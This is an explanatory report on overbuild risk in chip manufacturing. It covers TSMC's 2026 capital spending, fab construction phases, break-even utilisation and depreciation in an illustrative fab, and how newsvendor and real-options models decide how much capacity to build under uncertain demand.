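# Overbuild risk in chip manufacturing: fixed costs, uncertain demand and the funding of new capacity

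## How chip factories are planned, paid for and filled

Overbuild risk is the risk a chipmaker takes when it pays for a factory before anyone knows whether the chips will sell for enough to recover the cost. A large new fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build. It has little use beyond making chips and loses value as newer manufacturing processes arrive, so the owner can't get most of the money back if demand falls short. When demand exceeds capacity, as it did for AI chips through 2026, customers can't get enough chips for years because chipmakers can't add fabs quickly.

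In January 2026 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, planned capital expenditure (capex, meaning spending on buildings, machines and other long-lived assets) of $52 billion to $56 billion for the year. Its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, was worried about the sum and told analysts that spending it carelessly "will be a big disaster to TSMC for sure" (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

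### Who makes an AI chip, and who pays for the factories

Nvidia, for example, designs AI processors but owns no fabs. It sends its designs to TSMC, a foundry, or company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC forms the circuits on wafers at a leading-edge node, the newest generation of manufacturing process. Separately, a memory maker (SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron) produces high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package using a process called CoWoS. Other firms build the packages into servers, and the final buyer is usually a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips.

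A shortage at any one of these steps holds up the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM as the three main bottlenecks, all in short supply since 2023. It estimates that chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost about $53 billion to produce in 2025, excluding servers, buildings and power. TSMC has most of the world's capacity at the 3 and 5 nanometre nodes and nearly all CoWoS capacity. By July 2026, packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth, Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A new wafer fab can therefore have too little useful work even when demand for chips is strong, if packaging or memory capacity hasn't kept up.

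Each company mostly pays for its own plants. TSMC pays for its wafer fabs and packaging plants. Packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items take 10% to 20% of its 2026 budget, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion of the total it set in July. Memory makers pay for DRAM fabs, and hyperscalers pay for data centres. Governments also contribute. The US Department of Commerce awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in direct funding for its Arizona campus, according to Quartz (2026), though the planned cost of that campus has since grown to $265 billion.

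*From Moore’s Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes the foundry model as a way of turning the huge fixed cost of a chip factory into a cost the designer pays per wafer. If its chip sells poorly, the designer can order fewer wafers, unless it has agreed otherwise by contract, and the foundry is left with the idle machines. In return, the foundry gets a pool of customers. Demand for phones, cars and servers doesn't all fall in the same quarter, so a foundry can keep its machines busier than any one customer could.

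It is unclear how much protection the pool still gives. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. When an analyst asked about dependence on a few large customers, Wei said it was no concern, partly because many new companies were entering the AI industry. But new AI customers do little to spread the risk of a fall in demand for AI as a whole.

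### From bare land to full output

A fab project starts with land, permits and design. JE Dunn, an American building contractor, divides the construction that follows into three phases. In the "base build", crews put up the shell and supporting systems until the building can hold positive air pressure, which keeps dust out of the clean room. Next they install the "process laterals", the branch lines that carry gases, chemicals, water and power to each machine's position. In the third phase, they install the machines, which the industry calls tools. During qualification, which follows construction, engineers run test wafers until the process meets its specification and customers approve the chips. The owner then raises output towards the planned level, a stage called the ramp.

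Tool orders have to go in long before the clean room is ready. The newest lithography systems, which print the circuit patterns, cost about $380 million each, and their Dutch maker, ASML, sold only 44 machines of the extreme-ultraviolet type in the whole of 2024, as Quartz reports. A very large fab may hold 2,000 tools in 40,000 square metres of clean room, with some 50 connections per tool; those figures come from Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds fabs, by way of Semiconductor Digest. Fitting them takes specialists. TSMC announced a delay to its first Arizona fab, from 2024 to 2025, and Construction Briefing's *9 of the biggest semiconductor factory construction projects* gives the company's reason as a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment. (In the event the fab reached volume production in late 2024.)

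Published figures for the total time differ, mostly because they use different start and end points. Blaschitz counted 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe from permitting and design to the first production wafers, and cited one very large fab in Taiwan that took about 20. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* gives three to five years for a typical fab, which it describes as having 1,200 tools and costing only about $10 billion. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei put construction at two to three years and the ramp at another one to two. Wei has also cited more than five years, but that includes developing the manufacturing process and the product. For a firm adding capacity for a process that already works, three to five years from decision to full output seems a reasonable estimate.

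One year's spending therefore adds little to the same year's output. Asked in January whether the 2026 budget would bring supply and demand into balance by 2027, Wei said it would contribute "almost none" in 2026 and "a little bit" in 2027. The budget was aimed at supply in 2028 and 2029, so most of it depends on a forecast of what customers will want two or three years later. TSMC raised the budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion in July. In October it kept the budget unchanged even as it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

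Chipmakers can increase supply somewhat while new fabs are being built. TSMC said it would focus in 2026 and 2027 on getting more wafers from its existing fabs, and it has been converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production. These measures add only a little supply and can't replace a new fab.

A fab project becomes expensive to stop only late on, when the firm buys the machines. An analysis cited by Quartz puts machines at 70% to 80% of the cost of a modern fab. Blaschitz gives a similar split, with the facility taking $4 billion to $6 billion of a total above $20 billion. At Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, the building takes a slightly larger share, with $6 billion for construction and $11 billion for equipment. A firm that stops with a finished shell and no tools has therefore spent roughly a fifth to a third of the full price. That share is probably higher in America than in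 Taiwan, since Blaschitz estimates that construction costs about twice as much in America while the machines cost about the same.

TSMC has used this room to manoeuvre in several places.

- In Arizona it bought a second large piece of land, partly for flexibility. In July it announced another $100 billion of investment there, but Wei declined to give a firm schedule and said the pace would depend on the market and on customers' demand. An announcement of this kind commits very little money by itself.
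- Construction of the second fab at Kumamoto, in Japan, had begun by January 2026 with the choice of process still open. In April TSMC settled on 3 nanometres, with volume production in 2028.
- The second Arizona fab was a complete building without tools in January. By October crews were moving the tools in, and TSMC expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, as 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, records in a Chinese transcript of that month's call.

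Once the tools are installed, most of the cost is sunk, meaning that the owner can't recover it by selling or reusing the asset. The conversion of 5-nanometre tools shows that some tools can be reused if the owner has a busier node to move them to. This works best when only one product line is weak, because in a general slump every chipmaker has spare tools and few want to buy more.

### What counts as an overbuild

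An overbuild is finished capacity that its owner cannot use at prices that recover its cost over the fab's working life. The fab's operating cash flow each year is the number of wafers sold times the contribution per wafer (the price less the costs that vary with output), minus the fixed costs of running the fab. The fab is an overbuild if these cash flows, discounted at the return investors could have earned elsewhere, plus the final resale value of the building and machines, total less than the fab cost to build and equip.

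Overbuild risk is the chance of an overbuild multiplied by the loss it would cause, as judged when the company commits the money. A one-in-five chance of losing $10 billion is a risk of $2 billion. The risk is judged at that point because the eventual outcome doesn't reliably show whether the investment was sensible.

People often use "overbuild" for a temporary fall in utilisation, the share of a fab's capacity that is in use. In July 2026 Wei expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was unsure whether a dip would come in between. A dip would leave tools idle for some quarters and hurt profits, but the fabs could still earn back their cost over their lives. TSMC aims for healthy utilisation "through the cycle", which allows for bad years. For the first few quarters, a dip looks the same as an overbuild.

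A stock-market bubble is different from overbuilding, although analysts tend to raise the two together, as one did on the January call. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, and they can halve while every fab stays full. A fab can also fail to recover its cost when the stock market is calm. But an AI company whose shares have collapsed will find it harder to raise money for chips, and its orders may shrink a few months later.

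Chip buyers can also overinvest. A hyperscaler might buy more processors than it can power or earn money from. The foundry has already sold the wafers by then and its fabs look busy, so the loss falls on the hyperscaler. The foundry is hurt too if it has built capacity to serve that buyer and the buyer then cuts its orders. On the October call, an analyst, Laura Chen, asked TSMC how it would limit overbuilding if power, funding or scarce components held data centres back. High wafer consumption doesn't rule out overbuying. Epoch AI's estimates, for example, count a component as consumed whether the finished chip is running in a data centre or sitting in a warehouse.

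A finished shell with no tools in it, like the second Arizona fab in January 2026, is a borderline case. It can't make wafers, so under this definition it isn't finished capacity and can't be an overbuild. A company that abandoned such a shell would still have billions of dollars to write off, but that would be a fraction of the loss on an equipped fab. An empty building also adds nothing to the supply of chips, so it doesn't push down the price of anyone else's output. The money spent on a shell is better seen as the price of being able to expand quickly.

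The other case is a fab that runs at full capacity but sells wafers for less than their total cost. Suppose a wafer sells for $10,000, the costs that vary with output are $4,000 per wafer, and paying off the building and machines would take another $8,000 per wafer. The owner is right to keep the fab running, because each wafer earns $6,000 towards the building and machines and an idle fab would earn nothing, but that is still $2,000 too little. If the shortfall lasts for the life of the fab, the fab is an overbuild even at 100% utilisation, and anyone who looks only at utilisation will miss it.

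Intel faced this kind of choice over DRAM in the 1980s. Rumelt's *Intel's Fall From Grace* points out that the business covered its direct costs in most years, but Andrew Grove, one of the company's leaders, judged it on fully allocated costs. Those include a share of company-wide overhead, and Intel by its own account had overhead suited to a much larger company. A product line can fail to cover its fully allocated costs even if its own fab was worth building, so the case isn't a clean example of an overbuild.

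### Why foundries and memory makers carry different risks

A foundry makes chips to order. The customer designs its chip for one foundry's process, using that foundry's design rules, and would have to rework much of the design to move to a rival. Customers now start working with TSMC at least two to three years before production. So a foundry knows a good deal about who is likely to use a new fab and for what.

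Ordinary DRAM is close to a commodity. The chips follow common standards, computer makers can switch suppliers fairly easily, and the price moves with the balance of total supply and demand. A memory maker can nearly always sell its output at some price. A foundry can't rely on price cuts to fill its fabs, because it can't make chips that nobody has designed for its process. Excess capacity therefore tends to leave a foundry with idle tools, whereas a memory maker's fabs stay full while prices collapse, at least until memory makers cut production.

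A foundry's risk depends mainly on its own customers and whether they stay. A memory maker's risk also depends on what its rivals build. Even if it forecasts its customers' needs perfectly, it can lose money because two rivals built fabs at the same time. Its own new fab can also lower the price of everything its older fabs make.

In return for bearing this, memory makers earn much more in a boom. TSMC reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 67.7% for the second quarter of 2026, and Wei joked that he envied a memory company's 86%. TSMC could presumably have charged more in a shortage this severe. Wei said a sudden fourfold or fivefold price rise would ruin its customers, and the company calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic". Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said price rises over the last few years had only offset inflation in tools, materials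 and labour. A foundry that charges less than it could in a boom has less profit to cushion a downturn, and relies more on keeping its fabs full.

HBM falls in between. It is a type of DRAM, and memory makers produce it with much of the same equipment as ordinary DRAM, but a supplier has to qualify it for a particular processor and only a handful of companies buy it in quantity. Some HBM also depends on foundry capacity. TSMC lists base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of HBM stacks, among the products of its 3-nanometre fabs. If AI demand fell, a memory maker could turn part of its HBM capacity back to ordinary DRAM, where the extra supply would put downward pressure on prices too.

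## Unamortised fixed costs and the break-even rate of use

A fab costs almost as much to own when it is half empty as when it is full, so a moderate fall in orders or prices can wipe out its profit. But an accounting loss is a poor guide to what the owner should do next, because it includes both money already spent and costs that would end if the fab stopped running.

### Fixed, sunk and unamortised costs

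A fixed cost doesn't change with the number of wafers made. Engineers' salaries, clean-room air handling and maintenance contracts are mostly fixed, while spending on silicon and chemicals rises with output. A sunk cost is one the owner can't recover, such as most of the price of installed tools. An unamortised cost is the part of an asset's purchase price that the owner hasn't yet charged as depreciation. A new fab has large costs of all three kinds, which is probably why people confuse them.

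If a fab's owner bought its machines eight years ago and has since charged their full price against income, their unamortised cost is zero. The purchase price is still sunk, and the fab still has large fixed costs because it needs engineers, power and clean air every day.

Suppose a chipmaker bought a tool last year for $10 million, has depreciated it by $2 million and could sell it to another chipmaker today for $7 million. The unamortised cost is $8 million, but only $3 million of the purchase price is sunk. The sunk part depends on the market for used tools. In a slump the tool might sell for $1 million, and then $9 million would be sunk.

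If the tool works only for a manufacturing process that nobody else runs, nearly the whole price is sunk from the day of installation. A year later, the owner still carries $8 million of that price on the balance sheet. If the process then loses its customers, the owner has to write the tool down, charging the lost value against income at once.

Intel (2025) reported a write-down of this kind in its second-quarter results, charging about $800 million for excess tools that it had no other use for. According to the newsletter More Than Moore, Intel had bought too many tools for its new fabs and used them to replace older tools in existing ones. Writing down the older tools was then worth more to Intel than selling them. The charge required no cash because Intel had already paid for the tools.

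### Accounting life and economic life

Chipmakers mostly use straight-line depreciation. They subtract an asset's expected resale value at the end of its life from its purchase price, then charge the rest against income in equal yearly amounts. In its 2025 accounts, TSMC depreciates machinery over five years and buildings over 10 to 20. Samsung Electronics' *Notes to the Consolidated Financial Statements* also list five years for machinery, but 15 or 30 for buildings. Intel's 2025 annual report lists three to eight years for machinery and 10 to 25 for buildings.

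By the end of August 2025, Micron had depreciated $63.1 billion of the $109.7 billion that its land, buildings, equipment and unfinished projects had cost, leaving $46.6 billion on its balance sheet (Micron, 2025).

Depreciation lags spending because companies like TSMC start to depreciate an asset only when it is ready for use. TSMC's capex rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026, TSMC expected its depreciation to grow by a high-teens percentage that year, mainly because its 2-nanometre fabs were starting up. At the end of 2025, Intel had $34.5 billion of construction in progress, nearly all of which had yet to appear as an expense on its income statement.

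The accounting life of a fab or tool is an estimate for financial reporting. Its economic life is how long it can bring in more cash than it costs to run, which can be much longer than the accounting life. In 2025, TSMC had a 6-nanometre process in its sixth year of volume production and an improved 5-nanometre process in its fifth. Any tools it bought to launch the 6-nanometre process and still uses there no longer add to its depreciation. On TSMC's January call, the UBS analyst Sunny Lin noted that revenue from a new node used to peak in its second or third year but now stays high into the fourth or fifth. Wei attributed this to new waves of customers that keep arriving after the first ones.

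The economic life can also be shorter than the accounting life, as it was for Intel's surplus tools. Intel reviews its estimates of useful life at least once a year, considering how quickly new nodes arrive and how many tools it can reuse in the next generation. A longer estimate immediately raises reported profit without changing anything in the fab.

### Break-even in an illustrative fab

A hypothetical fab costs $20 billion to build and equip, which its owner writes off in full over five years at $4 billion a year. Other fixed costs are $1.6 billion a year. The fab can make 600,000 wafers a year and sells them for $20,000 each. Variable costs are $4,000 per wafer, so the contribution per wafer is $16,000.

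At full use, the contributions add up to $9.6 billion a year. After the other fixed costs, the owner has $8 billion in cash, before interest and tax. After depreciation, it reports a profit of $4 billion. The share of capacity that the fab must use to break even is

annual fixed costs ÷ (yearly capacity × contribution per wafer).

The book break-even, which counts depreciation as a fixed cost, is $5.6 billion ÷ $9.6 billion, or 58%. Without depreciation, the cash break-even is $1.6 billion ÷ $9.6 billion, or 17%. Between these two rates of use, the owner reports a loss even though the fab brings in more cash than it uses. The table gives yearly results at the original price and at a price 30% lower.

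| Capacity in use | Cash at $20,000 a wafer | Profit at $20,000 | Cash at $14,000 a wafer | Profit at $14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8.0bn | $4.0bn | $4.4bn | $0.4bn |
| 75% | $5.6bn | $1.6bn | $2.9bn | −$1.1bn |
| 50% | $3.2bn | −$0.8bn | $1.4bn | −$2.6bn |
| 25% | $0.8bn | −$3.2bn | −$0.1bn | −$4.1bn |

Profit changes by a much larger percentage than sales, an effect known as operating leverage. If a fab running at full capacity loses 10% of its orders, its profit falls by 24%. At 75% of capacity, the same percentage loss of orders cuts profit by 45%, because fixed costs are unchanged and the starting profit is smaller. Profit also rises faster than sales when orders grow. In 2025 TSMC's revenue rose by 31.6% in Taiwan dollars and its earnings per share by 46.4%, and the company named higher utilisation as one of the main reasons for its wider gross margin.

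A price cut reduces profit more than an equal percentage loss of orders, because the owner still pays to make every wafer. When the price falls 30%, from $20,000 to $14,000, the contribution per wafer falls from $16,000 to $10,000. The book break-even rises from 58% to 93%, so the fab has to be almost full to avoid a book loss. The cash break-even rises only to 27%.

Memory prices do fall this much, though foundry prices are much steadier. In the five years to mid-2025, the yearly percentage change in the average price of DRAM ranged from a rise in the low teens to a fall in the high 40s, according to a Micron filing.

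The illustration overstates annual depreciation because it writes off the building as fast as the machines. If $5 billion of the cost were a building with a 20-year life, depreciation would be $3.25 billion a year and the book break-even about 51%. But the illustration also understates the financial strain of a new fab because it leaves out the ramp, when the owner pays most of the fixed costs but has few wafers to sell. TSMC expected the start of 2-nanometre production to take two to three percentage points off its gross margin in 2026, even with many mature fabs to dilute the effect.

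A fab can break even on the books without earning the return its investors require. If they require 10% a year and the fab lasts only five years, it has to bring in about $5.3 billion of cash each year, which takes 72% utilisation. If it lasts ten years and prices hold steady, 51% is enough. A fab that ran half full for ten years would report losses for the first five and profits of $3.2 billion a year for the next five. It would come very close to earning the 10%, so it would barely count as an overbuild. Ten years of steady prices is a generous assumption, but the utilisation a fab needs depends heavily on its economic life, which nobody knows when the money is committed.

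Write-downs don't settle the matter either, because companies test for them in different ways. Suppose the fab is half full in its first year and the owner expects six more years like it. The fab's book value, or unamortised cost, is $16 billion. The owner expects another $19.2 billion in cash, which is worth $13.9 billion when discounted at 10% a year. TSMC compares the book value with the discounted cash, or with the asset's net sale value if that is higher, so it would write off about $2.1 billion (assuming the tools would sell for little). Intel first compares the book value with the undiscounted cash, so it would write off nothing.

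### Why loss-making fabs keep running

At $14,000 a wafer and half use, the owner of the illustrative fab makes an accounting loss of $2.6 billion a year. Closing the fab would be worse because, even if closure saved all $1.6 billion of the other fixed costs, the owner would give up $1.4 billion of cash a year and would still have to write off the $20 billion, gradually or at once.

Closing a fab that is running at full capacity saves cash only if the price falls below about $6,700. Covering depreciation as well requires a price of about $13,300. Between those prices, the fab reports a loss every year, but the owner is right to keep it open. The price at which closing makes sense is probably lower than $6,700 in practice, because the owner would have to pay severance to close the fab and qualify the process again to reopen it.

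Intel had the same gap between profit and cash in 2025, on a larger scale. It reported an operating loss of $2.2 billion but took in $9.7 billion of cash from operations. Its depreciation, which reduced profit but used no cash, was $10.8 billion.

The owner of a fab with idle tools has a reason to accept even lower prices. Any wafer that sells for more than $4,000 adds cash, provided the discount doesn't spread to other customers. In a commodity market like ordinary DRAM it does spread, because buyers can see what others pay. Each memory maker still gains by selling one more wafer's worth of chips, as long as its own output is too small to move the price much. So the price can fall well below the level that pays for new fabs and stay there until demand grows or a producer cuts output.

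Cutting production is expensive for the company that does it. Suppose the owner of the illustrative fab sells all 600,000 wafers at $14,000 each and then cuts output by a fifth. It loses $1.2 billion of contribution. To recover that from the remaining 480,000 wafers, it needs the price to rise by $2,500, or 18%, and rivals that cut nothing get the same increase. A company that makes a third of the world's DRAM might find the cut worthwhile, but a small one almost never would.

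In a slump, at half use and $14,000, a fully depreciated fab reports a profit of $1.4 billion, while a new one reports a loss of $2.6 billion. Both bring in the same cash, though, so their owners have the same reason to keep them running. Heavy unamortised costs are therefore unlikely to support prices by driving companies out of the market. Bankruptcy may not help prices much either, since a buyer who pays less for the fab can run it at a profit.

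Accounting rules may add a small incentive in the same direction. A chipmaker normally counts fixed production costs as part of the cost of its wafers and charges them against income only when the chips sell. The exception is the cost of idle equipment, which Samsung Electronics keeps out of the value of its inventory. If full use counted as normal in the half-used illustrative fab, the owner would have to charge the idle half of the fixed costs, $2.8 billion, against income at once. By running the tools and storing the chips, the owner can report a smaller loss until it has to mark down chips that won't sell.

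Intel reports these idle costs as "excess capacity charges", which were $834 million in 2023, $174 million in 2024 and $493 million in 2025. These charges don't measure all of its spare capacity. Intel bases the normal level of use partly on how busy its factories were in the past, so a long period of low use presumably comes to count as normal.

### Should sunk costs matter at all?

Economics courses teach that sunk costs should not affect decisions. If a chipmaker cannot recover the $20 billion, only future costs and income matter, and worrying about unamortised costs seems irrational.

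The owner of a finished fab should compare the cash from running it with the cash from closing it, and ignore the purchase price. The arithmetic above depends on this. But before the owner commits the money, the whole $20 billion is still avoidable, and a sensible company will ask how likely it is to earn that back. It also has reason to be cautious because, once their fabs are built, both it and its rivals will keep running them at almost any chip price.

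Past investment still affects a company through its debts. Suppose the company borrowed half the cost of the illustrative fab at 6% interest and repays the principal in equal parts over five years. It owes $2.6 billion in the first year. Adding this to the other fixed costs raises the cash break-even from 17% to 44% at the original price, and from 27% to 70% at the lower one. A half-full fab selling wafers at $14,000 brings in $1.4 billion after its other costs, too little to cover the debt payments, though running it is still the owner's best option.

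The company also needs cash for the next node. At full use and $20,000 a wafer, the illustrative fab earns enough to pay for a replacement of the same price in two and a half years. At half use it takes more than six years, by which time the fab may be well behind. ICLE says a chipmaker that falls a single node behind can lose customers for years, and argues that the leaders have to put much of their profit into the next round to keep their place. So the harm from an overbuild can exceed the money lost on the fab.

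A half-empty fab would be a minor problem for TSMC but could force Intel to give up a later project. In 2025 TSMC generated NT$2.3 trillion in cash from operations, spent NT$1.3 trillion on capex, and ended the year with $98 billion in cash and securities. Intel spent about $17.7 billion on plant and equipment but generated only $9.7 billion in operating cash. It also had $47.2 billion of borrowings, and several credit rating downgrades had made further borrowing more expensive.

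Unamortised cost is a rough sign of trouble, because a company that has not finished depreciating a fab has often not finished paying for it either. The unamortised cost does not matter in itself, so two companies with the same debts, cash and prospects should make the same decisions even if only one has written its fab down to zero.

### Moving, delaying and reusing capacity

An owner can reduce the loss if it can use the tools for other production. TSMC converts 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production and shares capacity more flexibly among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre nodes. Huang listed both among the reasons for the company's high profitability. TSMC has also cut its capacity for older, smaller wafers to make better use of its resources.

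The gain can be large compared with the number of tools moved. Suppose the illustrative fab is half full at the original price, and the owner moves a fifth of its equipment, by value, to a busier node that would otherwise have needed new tools. The move shifts $0.8 billion of annual depreciation away from the fab, equal to the fab's loss, and the remaining tools can still make every wafer that customers want. The company gains only because it avoids buying other tools. The example ignores the cost of converting the tools, which would reduce the gain.

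A chipmaker can limit the loss earlier on by delaying the purchase of tools. If the shell of the illustrative fab costs $5 billion, leaving it empty costs about $0.5 billion a year at a 10% required return. Leaving a fully equipped fab idle costs about $2 billion a year in lost returns plus up to $1.6 billion a year in other fixed costs, while the tools age.

Intel has tried to slow down in this way, with mixed results. In July 2025 it cancelled planned projects in Germany and Poland and said it would further slow construction in Ohio to keep spending in line with demand. But chipmakers order tools ahead of the building work, and Intel's $800 million charge that summer was for surplus tools meant for new fabs. Contracts can also make delay expensive. Intel had sold the investment firm Apollo a 49% stake in a company with rights to the output of Fab 34, its fab in Ireland, and had promised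 to finish construction on schedule. When Intel decided it needed less capacity in the near term, it booked a loss of $755 million in 2024 for the damages it would owe for the delay.

Demand can also recover sooner than expected. A year after the write-down, Intel (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue had risen 25% and that it was "meaningfully increasing" its investment in equipment and clean-room space. This suggests that a company can go from too much equipment to too little within about a year, which is less time than it takes to build a fab. The write-down may still have been correct, since old tools with no use in 2025 may have had none in 2026 either.

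The building is the easiest part to use again. TSMC's figures of 10 to 20 years for buildings and five for machines imply that a shell can outlast two or more sets of tools. If the new tools fit the old clean room, re-equipping the illustrative fab would cost $15 billion, three quarters of the $20 billion cost of a new one.

### The rising cost of capacity

Each new node needs more capital for the same number of wafers. According to ICLE, a leading fab cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s and a few billion by the early 2000s, a trend the industry calls Rock's Law. In January 2026 TSMC said, without giving figures, that 1,000 wafers a month of capacity costs "substantially" more to build at its 2-nanometre node, N2, than at 3 nanometres, and that a later node, A14, will cost even more.

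If the increase were 25%, the illustrative fab would cost $25 billion. Depreciation would rise to $5 billion a year, and the book break-even would rise from 58% to 69% at the same wafer price. To bring it back to 58%, the owner would have to charge about $22,900 a wafer, 14% more than before.

TSMC raises its prices with each new node. When Lin asked why customers would accept this while the cost per transistor was rising, Wei answered that performance was improving faster than cost, so the chips were still better value. If he is right, the break-even rate need not rise much. But the owner would still have $25 billion at stake in a fab that makes no more wafers than the old one. At half use, the fab's book loss would be about $0.9 billion a year instead of $0.8 billion.

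## How much capacity to build when demand is uncertain

A chipmaker that builds too much capacity pays for idle tools, and one that builds too little turns away profitable orders. The right amount depends on which mistake costs more, and on whether the company can delay the decision until it knows more about demand.

### The newsvendor rule

A newsvendor has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Leftover papers are worth almost nothing, but running out means lost sales. *Newsvendor Networks* (Van Mieghem and Rudi, 2002) describes this model as a basis for decisions about capacity as well as stock. Arrow, Harris and Marschak had earlier solved a more general version in *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951), for any organisation that must stock up before it knows demand.

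A chipmaker can apply the rule by considering one more wafer of yearly capacity at a time. Let m be the contribution per wafer and c the yearly cost of the capacity to make one wafer. The company pays c whatever happens, but earns m only if demand is high enough to use the extra capacity. It should therefore keep adding capacity as long as

m × (chance that demand exceeds capacity) > c.

The company stops adding capacity when the chance that demand exceeds capacity has fallen to c/m. The chance that capacity covers demand is then (m − c)/m, so the company builds up to that percentile of its demand forecast.

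In the illustrative fab, m is $16,000 and c is $9,333, which is $5.6 billion of yearly fixed costs, including depreciation, divided by 600,000 wafers. With these values, the company should plan for the 42nd percentile of demand. The ratio c/m, 58%, is also the fab's book break-even utilization rate, so a company that needs high utilization to break even should plan for a low percentile of demand.

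Suppose a chipmaker is planning several such fabs and expects demand to follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 1 million wafers a year. The table shows its best capacity and expected profit at two prices and two levels of uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation of demand.

| Price of a wafer | Percentile | Standard deviation (wafers) | Best capacity (wafers) | Expected yearly profit |
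|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 42 | 300,000 | 937,000 | $4.8bn |
| $20,000 | 42 | 600,000 | 874,000 | $3.1bn |
| $30,000 | 64 | 300,000 | 1.11 million | $13.8bn |
| $30,000 | 64 | 600,000 | 1.22 million | $11.1bn |

Greater uncertainty about demand can lead the company to build either more or less capacity, depending on the price of a wafer. At $20,000 a wafer it builds less, and at $30,000 it builds more. The effect reverses at about $22,700, where a wafer contributes twice what its capacity costs. Above that price, the company loses more from an unfilled order than from an idle tool.

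Uncertainty does reduce expected profit at both prices, but it is hard to measure how much uncertainty a chipmaker faces. In *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand*, Kanungo, Mubarik and colleagues (2023) found that PC shipments over four years had a standard deviation of 27.8% of their mean, and that shipments by individual PC makers varied more. Some of this variation is probably seasonal, so the figure overstates how unpredictable demand is. But they also found that leading forecasters' estimates of the chip industry's yearly revenue were off by $30 billion to $40 billion from 2018 to 2021, even when made in the middle of the year. Forecasts made three years ahead are presumably less accurate.

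The fab's economic life can affect the best capacity more than the level of uncertainty does. The $9,333 includes depreciation but no return for investors. If they require 10% a year and the fab lasts five years, the capacity costs about $11,500 per wafer and the percentile falls to 28. At the lower level of uncertainty, the best capacity is then 829,000 wafers. If the fab lasts ten years instead, the percentile is 49 and the best capacity is 996,000 wafers.

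The best capacity also depends on the cost of turning customers away. Arrow and his co-authors included a "depletion penalty" for running out, and suggested that a commercial firm could estimate it from the customers it permanently loses after a shortage. At $20,000 a wafer, a penalty of about $2,700 per missing wafer raises the percentile from 42 to 50, which removes the reason to build below expected demand. Kanungo and colleagues set the penalty in their model of a chip company equal to the full price of the chip. A penalty that large would raise the percentile to 74 and the best capacity to 1.19 million wafers. That penalty is probably too high for a foundry whose customers have no other supplier, but no one can observe the true figure directly.

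The rule assumes a fixed price, so it suits a foundry better than a memory maker, which loses more from weak demand because DRAM prices fall too.

Chipmakers also have to decide how much of each kind of capacity to build. *Capacity Management, Investment, and Hedging* (Van Mieghem, 2003) works through an example of a disk-drive company with a separate assembly line for each of two products and one shared test facility. The company expects to sell 300,000 of each drive. Test capacity costs $80 per drive, and assembly capacity costs $30 for one product and $20 for the other. The most profitable plan has test capacity for 600,000 drives, equal to the expected total, but assembly capacity for 350,000 of each. The extra assembly capacity costs $2.5 million and adds $8.75 million to expected operating profit, because the company can make more of whichever drive is in higher demand. Under this plan,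 at least one facility always has spare capacity.

By the same reasoning, TSMC should keep more spare capacity in packaging than in its wafer fabs, because packaging costs much less and a shortage of it can hold up far more expensive wafers. Yet packaging was a bottleneck in July 2026. TSMC probably underestimated demand or couldn't expand quickly enough, since deliberately keeping packaging capacity this short would have saved it little.

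A company shouldn't necessarily build for the peak of a boom, even when it can see the peak coming. Van Mieghem describes a 2002 study by Angelus and Porteus that models a product whose demand rises and then falls. The company in the model can add capacity and later shed it, and it does best by accepting a higher chance of a shortage at the peak than at any other time, because capacity added then has few busy years ahead of it.

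### The option value of waiting

Unlike the newsvendor, who has to order in the morning or not at all, a chipmaker can often wait until next year to build, when it may know more about demand.

Suppose a $20 billion fab has an equal chance of being worth $40 billion or $8 billion. Its average value is $24 billion, so building now yields an expected gain of $4 billion. If the company waits a year and learns the fab's value, it builds only if that value is $40 billion, which gives it a half chance of gaining $20 billion. Discounted at 10%, that expected gain is worth $9.1 billion today. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than about $5.1 billion in lost profit and customers.

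The $5.1 billion is the option value of waiting, before subtracting any cost of delay. It comes from avoiding the $12 billion loss in the bad case, and it grows with uncertainty even when the fab's average value stays the same. The gain from waiting would be only $1.5 billion if the fab were worth either $32 billion or $16 billion, but $8.7 billion if it were worth either $48 billion or nothing.

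Waiting adds less when the company can recover more of its money. If moving the tools to another node raised the fab's value in the bad case from $8 billion to $14 billion, waiting would add only $2.1 billion. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* shows that companies are more willing to invest now if they can sell capacity later, and less willing if they can add it later. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, extended this to companies whose costs of adding or shedding capacity change over time. In the example, if the same fab would cost $25 billion next year, waiting would add $2.8 billion instead of $5.1 billion.

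Economists call this approach real options, because an unbuilt fab resembles a financial option, a right to buy something without the obligation to do so. Pindyck (1986), in *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, used it to work out how large a factory should be. In his model, the price falls as the company sells more, and demand moves up and down unpredictably. The company can add capacity at any time in small units and can leave a unit idle when prices are low, but it can never get its money back. It should add capacity until

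value of the next unit = its purchase cost + the value of the option to buy it later.

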